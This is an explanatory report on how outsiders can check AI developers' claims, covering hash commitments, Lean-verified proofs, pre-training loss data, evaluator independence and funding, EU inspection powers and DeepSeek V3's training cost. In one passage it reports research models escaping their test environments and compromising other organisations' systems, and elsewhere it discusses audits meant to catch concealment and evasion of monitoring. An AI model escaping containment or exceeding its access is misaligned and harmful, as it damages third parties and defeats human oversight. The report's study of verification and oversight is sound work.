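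Counts also depend on who decides what a vulnerability is. In November, Anthropic's automatic scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities to curl, without saying which model had found them. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed 5, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected the other 4. They had recently raised their threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, which somewhat lowered the number they confirmed.

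The evidence therefore supports half of Anthropic's claim well. Mythos Preview was an advance in exploiting vulnerabilities, but its gain in finding them on a fixed budget is unclear. Epoch thinks its practical advantage in finding flaws came more from raising fewer false alarms and ranking them better by severity, which saves the people who check the flaws a lot of time.

### Outputs that anyone can check

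Outsiders can verify some outputs without access to the model or trust in its owner. The clearest case is a proof written for Lean, a program that checks mathematics. The author writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language. Whoever the author is, a small core program then checks that every step follows from the definitions, the accepted axioms and earlier results.

On December 4, 2026, OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which it attributed to an unnamed internal model. The conjecture said that any smooth four-dimensional space with the topology of a sphere can be mapped to the ordinary sphere and back smoothly, without corners or sudden changes of direction. OpenAI's Lean proof refutes it by establishing that a counterexample exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026)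 reports that a separate public build accepted the proof, which used only Lean's standard axioms and had no missing steps.

An outsider who wants to be sure has a short list of things to check. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) shows what this involves:

- The auditors saved an exact copy of the release, so that later changes couldn't confuse the matter.
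- They compared the formal theorem with the conjecture. A proof of a subtly different statement would be valid but beside the point.
- They searched 1,931 files for placeholders that stand in for unproved steps, and for extra axioms that could smuggle in the conclusion. They found none outside a template file that isn't part of the proof.

The proof files contain 327,902 lines, but people need to understand only the final statement and the definitions it uses, because running Lean checks the rest of the proof.

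The check covers only what OpenAI translated into Lean. OpenAI's six papers also claim that infinitely many such exotic spheres exist, which the formal theorem does not cover. They also give a second argument for the counterexample, based on tools that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped develop. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) points out that this argument has no Lean proof yet ("so maybe it is nonsense!") and invites others to help write one.

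Checking the proof in Lean also doesn't show how it came about. OpenAI's own account is the only evidence for what the work cost, how many attempts the model made, how many other problems it failed to solve and how much staff helped. The proof shows that OpenAI could get this result at least once, by some combination of people and machines. A claim that the model can do such work alone, routinely or cheaply needs other evidence.

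Outsiders can check published software patches in much the same way. When maintainers fix a flaw, anyone can compare the code before and after, and a good report includes a test that triggers the flaw in the old version but not the new one. The curl project also posts the reports for people to read and dispute. A patch shows that the flaw was real, but not whether a model found it unaided or how much the search cost.

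### Commitments to secret findings

A developer that has found a serious vulnerability can't responsibly publish the details until someone has fixed it, but in the meantime it can publish a cryptographic commitment. To make one, the developer runs its description of the flaw through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file changes the whole string. Nobody is known to be able to recover an unpredictable file from its string, or to produce a second file with the same string.

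Anthropic published fingerprints of this kind for undisclosed vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview, using SHA-3, a standard hash function. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can release the original description, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint and compare. A match proves that the description existed when Anthropic published the fingerprint and that nobody has altered it since. Anthropic therefore can't take credit for flaws that others discovered later.

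Until a developer publishes the description behind a fingerprint, the fingerprint proves very little, because a description of an imaginary flaw produces one that looks just as good. Wiblin argues that making claims others can later falsify suggests confidence, since Anthropic's credibility would suffer if it couldn't back them up. That argument is sound only if people keep track of the claims. A developer could publish a hundred fingerprints, reveal the thirty best findings and let everyone forget the other seventy. Readers can guard against this by counting the fingerprints whose descriptions remain unpublished, and a developer can make its fingerprints more convincing by setting a date for publishing all the descriptions. Even then, a fingerprint doesn't show whether a model or a person found the flaw.

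### Reanalysing a developer's own data

A developer may also publish measurements that nobody else can take. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released a record of the company's pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pre-training but before post-training. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the loss is an average over the tokens that actually came next:

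> loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the correct token)

A lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, and its logarithm equals the loss.

The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a reanalysis for METR, fits the losses with two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability that OpenAI's best models assigned to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it.

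METR could test whether OpenAI's numbers show an acceleration, but it couldn't produce the numbers itself because the code and models are private. Readers have to trust that OpenAI listed every model, ran them all in the same way and kept the test code out of the training data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test set is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

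OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and he is concerned that it may not have corrected for this. If the losses on a passage add up to 100, the average is 1.00 over 100 tokens but 1.11 over 90 longer tokens, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. An uncorrected change would have hidden some of the early progress and made the ratio of 7.1 too high, but it wouldn't explain the rapid fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

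METR's lines imply an average fall of roughly 0.05 a year over the whole period, and the 2026 rate is about three times that. Even if these numbers are accurate, they don't establish why the fall sped up. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the recent rate is partly catch-up and won't last.

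Loss also doesn't translate directly into ability. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 also had about equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which the loss doesn't capture. Broad capability indexes also don't show the break in trend seen in the loss. METR hypothesizes that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use long outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

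OpenAI had mixed interests in publishing the record. Pachocki acknowledges that it shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, which makes it more credible than an ordinary boast. He was also arguing for loss as a shared safety measure across the industry. Anthropic's chief science officer replied twelve days later with his company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. A second company's curve can show whether an acceleration is peculiar to OpenAI, but the two companies' loss levels aren't comparable unless both use the same text and correct for their different tokens. An outside body could help by supplying fresh text for every developer to test its models on, though it would still have to trust them to report the results honestly.

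Sometimes an outside evaluator sees the underlying data but can't share it. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) reports that METR published a chart of the abilities of Anthropic's models, some identified only by number, but wasn't allowed to share most of the data behind it. METR had argued against a single jump with the arrival of Mythos, but when dprkay redrew the chart with different trend lines, a jump followed by somewhat faster progress fitted the points quite well. Readers could test METR's interpretation against the published points, but had to trust METR that the points were accurate.

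### Claims withheld for security

In early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments, and had told the US government. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* says that they have restricted access to the findings and that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Outsiders can't check whether the weaknesses exist or whether they are harmless for now, but if they do exist, the companies have a good reason to keep the details secret.

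Two rivals making the claim together adds less support than it seems to, because both benefit from a reputation for powerful models and both would want to calm the public whether or not the danger was small. The reaction of people who know more is better evidence. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026), the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The agency would be less likely to ask if its experts thought the findings had no substance. But it might also ask as a precaution, and it has its own reasons to want to control research on codes.

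In some cases a company could prove that it has a method without revealing it. An outsider would set a puzzle that nobody can solve by known means, and the company would return only the answer. For example, the outsider could multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors, which anyone can check by multiplying them. The drawback is that attackers would learn that a method exists and roughly where to look. This approach also works only for weaknesses that someone can exploit in practice. Many results in cryptography only reduce an impossible amount of computation to a smaller but still impossible amount, and the companies' statement that there is no immediate threat would fit such results.

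When companies keep their findings secret, independent cryptographers could examine the details in confidence, or the companies could publish cryptographic hashes of the findings now and the findings themselves later. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), and warns that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, secrecy will protect the public only for a while, and companies would lose little by publishing the hashes now and setting a date to release the findings.

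## Who pays and chooses the evaluator

An outside evaluator can usually examine a closed model only on terms the developer accepts. The developer may pay for the work, choose which versions and records the evaluator sees, remove passages from the report, and decide whether to invite the evaluator back. An evaluator can depend on the developer in all these ways even if the developer doesn't own it or tell it what to find.

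### FrontierMath and o3

In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved over 25% of them, compared with about 2% for the next best model. The same day, Epoch added a line to its FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Few people noticed until January 2025, when a LessWrong post reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. According to BusinessGhana, many of the academics who contributed problems hadn't known of OpenAI's involvement.

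Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see nearly all the solutions. OpenAI had promised not to train on them, but only verbally. Under the contract, Epoch couldn't reveal the partnership until around o3's launch. So when OpenAI announced o3's score on a test it had run itself, the public didn't know that it had paid for the benchmark or could see the answers. Epoch's lead mathematician said that he believed the score, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 independently.

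Epoch did so in April 2025, after OpenAI released o3, and measured about 10%. OpenAI and the outside testers offered several explanations:

- Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold or let the model compute for longer.
- ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version was a different model and that every released version used less computing power.
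- An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use.
- OpenAI had used 180 problems, and Epoch used a later set of 290.

The change in problems can't explain the whole gap if the later set kept the original 180. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 were among the original 180, o3 would have scored only 16% on those. Computing power is the most likely main cause, because OpenAI's December results included a lower figure for o3 that matched Epoch's.

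The low score is slight evidence that OpenAI didn't train o3 on the answers, because a model that had memorised them should do well in anyone's test. However, the released model wasn't the one OpenAI had announced, which weakens this evidence.

Epoch admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to be open, and promised to tell future contributors at the outset about funding and data access. It also set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A much lower score on those problems than on the rest would suggest that a model had been trained on the answers. This check is weak because, for a model that scores about 25%, the gap between the two scores would have to be about 13 points to be statistically significant.

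Epoch took OpenAI's money and still published a score that embarrassed the company. Keeping the arrangement secret did more harm than the funding itself, because for a month readers treated FrontierMath as a test that no developer had seen.

### What payment does to findings

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The state required heavily polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

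The trial covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians did back-checks, repeating a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, while back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit. Auditors on the new terms were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the terms of the work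 mattered more than which firm did it.

AI developers face a similar temptation when a dangerous result would oblige them to add costly safeguards. But the trial changed several things at once, so it can't show what central payment would achieve without back-checks. Back-checks also work best when there is a correct reading for a second technician to find, and many questions about AI don't have one yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Honest reports also probably changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator could punish the plants, a power that most AI evaluators lack.

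Medicine provides broader but weaker evidence. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by source of funding. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 50% of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

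Sponsorship wasn't random, and manufacturers may simply pay for trials of their most promising products. But the conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often, which better products wouldn't explain. The sponsored studies were no worse than the others on standard measures of quality, and they were better at concealing from participants and staff who received which treatment. Any bias must therefore come largely from choices those measures miss, such as comparing a drug with a weak alternative or leaving a bad result unpublished. AI developers can make the same choices when they pick benchmarks and rival models. The 27% figure doesn't carry over to AI, because it reflects how medicine is regulated and how medical research is published.

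### Dependence without a fee

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its internal records. METR had already begun such an assessment at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

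Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and say where they rested on redacted material. Readers can therefore rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement, but they can't check most of the reasoning.

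*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. It also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. But METR has contradicted Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic probably wouldn't have written that, though a finding that put METR's access at risk would be a harder test of its independence.

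Formal rules on independence can miss ties between evaluators and developers. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, includes a checklist question in its AEF-1 standard about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found that one person on METR's assessment had been discussing a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed the talks, but the correct answer to the checklist question was still "No". By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

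Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, has links to two rival developers. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, as Bak-Coleman notes, and OpenAI named it as one of four embedded assessors in November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a press report that OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire turned the offer down. Both companies have given Goodfire reasons to care how well they do, though there is no evidence that either controls its findings.

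### Who chooses, and who pays

In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with AI developers and accept no payment that depends on their findings. A developer can easily meet the last condition and still give evaluators a reason to be lenient. A plant in Gujarat didn't need to tie an auditor's fee to the result, because it could hire a more lenient auditor the next year.

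Letting a developer choose its evaluator can distort findings even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators would judge a model with independent, normally distributed errors, and the developer knows from their past work who tends to be lenient. If it can pick the most favourable of the five, the published verdict will be about 1.2 standard deviations too favourable on average. Assigning evaluators at random removes this bias, no matter who pays them.

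*Frontier AI Auditing* ties its rules on independence to its four levels of assurance. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | What an audit can catch | What it would miss | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | Standard disclosure of conflicts | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Carelessness and cherry-picked results | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | Waiting periods between jobs, varied income, disclosed terms | $1 million or more |
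| 3 | Most concealment, including major hidden training runs | Collusion, tampered hardware or monitoring | Payment from someone other than the developer | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

The developer may still pay the auditor at the first two levels. In January 2026 the paper described the upper two as not yet feasible. Its authors have a stake too, since some work for METR and Apollo Research, which would probably carry out such audits. A second-level audit would add less than 1% to the cost of developing a leading model, so the developer's reluctance to give up control is probably a bigger obstacle than the expense.

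Developers could pay into a common fund, with a separate body choosing the evaluators. No single company could then punish a harsh report by withholding a fee, though the industry could still shrink the fund if it disliked the results. A compulsory levy would prevent that. Charitable funding avoids the developers' money, but donors may have interests of their own. Bak-Coleman finds that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

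### Fixing the tests and the right to publish

Developers and evaluators can agree on the tests, the model version and the computing budget before anyone sees a result, as CAISI did with its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4. A similar agreement for o3 would have made clear in December 2024 which version had scored 25%. A second evaluator could also repeat a random sample of the results. If the first evaluator had falsified five results and the second repeated a fifth of the total, there would be a 67% chance that the sample included at least one of the five.

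The right to publish is harder to settle, because some information really is confidential. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, which has six people working inside the company for four months, shows one compromise. Mowshowitz quotes the terms:

- OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.
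- Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently.
- If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

The last term lets readers draw conclusions from a refusal. Those conclusions would be firmer if someone outside the company who was bound to secrecy decided whether each redaction was necessary.

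After developers promised more access, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to ensure the results are useful. Access lets an evaluator look for evidence, but before others can rely on what it finds, the evaluator has to state a specific claim, say what would have counted against it, and publish enough for them to judge it. METR, for example, had unusually deep access in its work at Anthropic but had to withhold much of what persuaded it. Cotra adds that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly verify or falsify.

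### Legal powers to inspect

Developers can withdraw voluntary access, and their written policies offer little protection against that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies and found independent oversight largely absent. Seven scored zero for involving even an internal auditor.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to compel access to general-purpose models, through the developer's interface or by other means, including the source code. It can evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also restrict a model's sale and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The Commission can therefore choose the evaluator and punish violations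 the evaluator finds, two things that made the Gujarat reform work.

These powers cover only some of the claims that outsiders want to check. The Commission can order an evaluation to investigate large-scale risks, or to assess whether a company has complied with the law when its documents don't show this. A claim that a model beats a rival or was cheap to train would not normally be grounds for an evaluation.

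The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. This matters because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz points out in *Who checks what AI can do?* that outsiders had no way to discover or verify these incidents independently. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority.

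Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes from these incidents that evaluators who examine only the finished model start too late. Apollo gains if developers accept this, because it is an embedded evaluator. The argument is still sound for these incidents, since they happened before there was a finished model to test.

### The costs of outside evaluation

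Every evaluator with deep access is another target for thieves. METR's security update (2026) describes two attacks. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave them paid use of public models, and in May others probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but calls both incidents near-misses. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards, so developers have a legitimate reason to limit access as well as a self-interested one.

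Evaluators can work on the developer's premises or on computers the developer monitors. This protects the model's weights, but may let the developer watch the tests and prepare for the next round. A secure computing environment could hide the weights from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot of this kind, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2026. An earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used only small models that weren't in public use, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

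Requiring strict independence also shrinks an already small pool of experts. Bak-Coleman objects that a researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on a METR report covering the company, and that the report's checklist didn't mention this. Yet a former employee knows where problems are likely to be. AI evaluators could borrow a rule from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which let an expert with a relevant commercial tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects.

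A single official evaluator would not depend on developers' fees, but governments have stakes of their own, and officials may hope to work for the companies they inspect. The UK institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show that even a government body may need a developer's cooperation to get access to an unreleased model. In a letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks each company to admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements, which would make it harder for one captured evaluator to mislead everyone. But each additional evaluator needs staff, who are scarce, and increases the risk that secrets will leak.

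## What a model cost to train

Outsiders can check much of a cost claim with simple arithmetic. If a developer publishes the size of a model and the amount of text it trained on, anyone can estimate the computation required, and from that the chips, time and money. In the best-known case, DeepSeek said that V3, which it released in December 2024, cost $5.576 million to train. That figure fits what outsiders know about the model, and most of the dispute over it was about costs it did not include.

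### Checking DeepSeek's sums

DeepSeek counted its costs in GPU-hours, meaning one chip running for one hour. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* breaks the total down:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
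| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

To check the hours, an outsider can start from a standard approximation:

> training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six per weight per token.

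V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many small networks of which only a few handle any given token. It has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

> 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The pre-training hours come to 9.6 billion GPU-seconds, so each chip averaged about 343 trillion useful operations a second. An H800 can in theory do about 989 trillion a second with 16-bit numbers, and twice that with the less precise 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek used for most of the heavy calculation. Utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that goes into useful work, was therefore about 35% of the 16-bit peak, or 17% of the 8-bit peak.

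Other developers' runs suggest that 35% utilisation is ordinary. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours. It trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives a utilisation of 33%. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that Apertus-70B, a Swiss public project, took about 6 million GPU-hours for a similar number of tokens, which gives 29%. Llama needed 11 times as many GPU-hours as V3 and uses 11 times as many weights for each token. V3 was cheaper mainly because it does less calculation per token, so DeepSeek didn't need extraordinary speed from its chips.

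The chips look slow by the 8-bit standard. Epoch AI, which checked the figures in early 2025, thought the main question was why the run had cost so much. It attributed the cost to V3's experts sitting on different chips, which have to keep sending each other data. Without DeepSeek's measures to reduce this traffic, one of the several transfers required for each token would have added up to 11 days of a 55-day run.

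Published utilisation figures for V3 vary widely because analysts count the operations differently and divide by different peaks:

| Operations counted | Peak speed per chip (trillion a second) | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × N × D | 989 (16-bit) | 35% |
| 6 × N × D | 1,979 (8-bit) | 17% |
| 6 × N × D, by Epoch AI | 1,500 (8-bit, for a slower version of the chip) | 23% |
| DeepSeek's count, including attention | 989 (16-bit) | 39% |
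| DeepSeek's count, with attention in full | 989 (16-bit) | 44% |

The last two rows come from a later DeepSeek paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). Unlike the simple formula, they include attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. The paper also gives a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours, almost exactly what DeepSeek had reported five months earlier. The two papers are consistent, but both rely on DeepSeek's own measurements.

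### What the calculation would miss

V3's weights are public, so outsiders can confirm its parameter count, N. Epoch calculated from the dimensions in the model's configuration file that the routed experts, which are each used for only some tokens, contain 653 billion weights. That fits the stated total of 671 billion. Outsiders can't tell from the weights how many tokens DeepSeek used or how long the chips ran. If DeepSeek had halved both the token count and the chip time in its report, the cost would have looked half as large and the utilisation would have been the same.

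A lie like that might make a model look too good for its stated computation, and some sceptics thought V3 did. Llama 3 70B used about twice as much computation and did considerably worse on benchmarks. Epoch attributed the difference to V3's better design. A gap of that size isn't surprising, because the analyst firm SemiAnalysis cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls fourfold each year, or by a factor of 2.5 over the eight months between the two releases. Demis Hassabis, playing down DeepSeek's achievement, told Sun and Mackenzie that the company was "not an outlier on the efficiency curve". If he was right, the claimed cost of the final run is easier to believe.

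The calculation would also not reveal a moderate understatement of the hours alone. If pre-training had taken 4 million GPU-hours, utilisation would have been 23% of the 16-bit peak, which is poor but possible. A claim of half a million hours would have been easy to reject, because it implies 92% utilisation even against the 8-bit peak. If DeepSeek reported its token count honestly, the true number of hours is probably within a factor of two of its figure.

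The price of $2 per GPU-hour is an assumption, and the cost is proportional to it. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own formulas to predict 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to DeepSeek's total, but a cost of only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper computing. The agreement on hours is weaker confirmation than it looks, because it depends on a rule of thumb of 20 tokens of training data per weight, which the paper applies to all 671 billion weights. Applying the rule to only the 37 billion weights in use at a time would have given 0.74 trillion tokens instead of 13.4 trillion.

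### Costs outside the final run

DeepSeek's report states that its $5.6 million figure excludes "the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to measure its effect.) People who repeated the figure often omitted this qualification. For example, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the $5.6 million as one-fiftieth of the cost of comparable models without mentioning the excluded costs.

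Critics then attacked the figure as though DeepSeek had presented it as the full cost of developing V3. In *DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis article, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) called the $6 million headline "wrong" and likened it to quoting the price of one component as the price of the whole product. They were right about the headline, but they also acknowledged that the figure in DeepSeek's paper covered only chip time for the pre-training run, which is roughly what DeepSeek had said.

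The dispute ran together several quantities:

| Cost | Public figure for DeepSeek | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| V3's final run | $5.576 million | DeepSeek's GPU-hours at an assumed $2 |
| Turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 | $294,000 | DeepSeek's GPU-hours at an assumed $2 |
| Research and failed runs | None | |
| Staff | None | |
| Buying servers | $1.6 billion | SemiAnalysis's estimate for the whole company |
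| Operating them | $944 million | SemiAnalysis's estimate for the whole company |
| Serving users | About $0.30 per million tokens of output | Calculated below |
| Price charged for R1 | $2.20 per million tokens of output | DeepSeek's price |

Other developers' spending gives a rough idea of the two missing figures. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that developing a model takes, in total, 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final run. For V3, that would be $7 million to $22 million. Denain and Wu's estimates suggest a higher total of $25 million to $58 million, if V3's final run took 9.6% to 22.6% of its development computing, as at the three companies they covered.

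Staff costs add a good deal to this. Cottier and colleagues estimate that they made up 29% to 49% of the development cost of four earlier models, including shares in the company. Combining the ranges gives a total of about $10 million to $110 million for developing V3. The range is wide because DeepSeek hasn't published what it spent on research and because it isn't clear which research to count. For example, a team spent several months developing V3's method of saving memory when handling long texts, but DeepSeek had already used it in V2. An accountant could charge that work to V2, to V3, or partly to each.

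Failed runs can also be expensive. DeepSeek reported that it never had to go back to an earlier saved copy while training V3. But according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, a failed training run probably delayed V4, its next major model, by months.

### SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion

Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 of the more powerful H100s. They put the cost of the servers at $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two companies use them for trading, research and serving users as well as for training.

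These figures don't contradict the $5.576 million. A fleet of 50,000 chips provides 438 million GPU-hours a year, and V3's training used less than 1% of that. Similarly, Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the training run cost only $40 million in hardware depreciation and electricity. The purchase cost is more useful for working out what it takes to enter the industry, and the cost of a single run for comparing how efficiently two models were trained.

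SemiAnalysis's estimates lend some support to DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Its two totals add up to about $2.5 billion for 50,000 chips. Spread over three to four years of continuous use, that comes to between $1.45 and $1.94 per GPU-hour. This average covers several types of chip, but it suggests that $2 was not unusually low.

The $1.6 billion figure is hard to assess because SemiAnalysis refers readers to its Accelerator Model, a paid product, for the details behind its chip count. Elsewhere in the article, SemiAnalysis was "confident" only that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on hardware. The article disputed the idea that DeepSeek had made large chip purchases unnecessary, a question on which SemiAnalysis's clients had money at stake. DeepSeek had the opposite incentive, since a reputation for doing a lot with few chips attracts customers and researchers.

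DeepSeek nevertheless very likely spent far more than $6 million in total. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips by 2021. DeepSeek's chief executive, quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, said that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips.

### What it costs to serve users

People also took DeepSeek's low prices as evidence of cheap training. When R1 appeared in January 2025, DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1. Price depends on the cost of running the model and on the seller's profit margin, and a company can sell below cost to win customers. Epoch thought R1 was so much cheaper mainly because OpenAI charged a large markup and DeepSeek a very small one. SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek was selling at cost.

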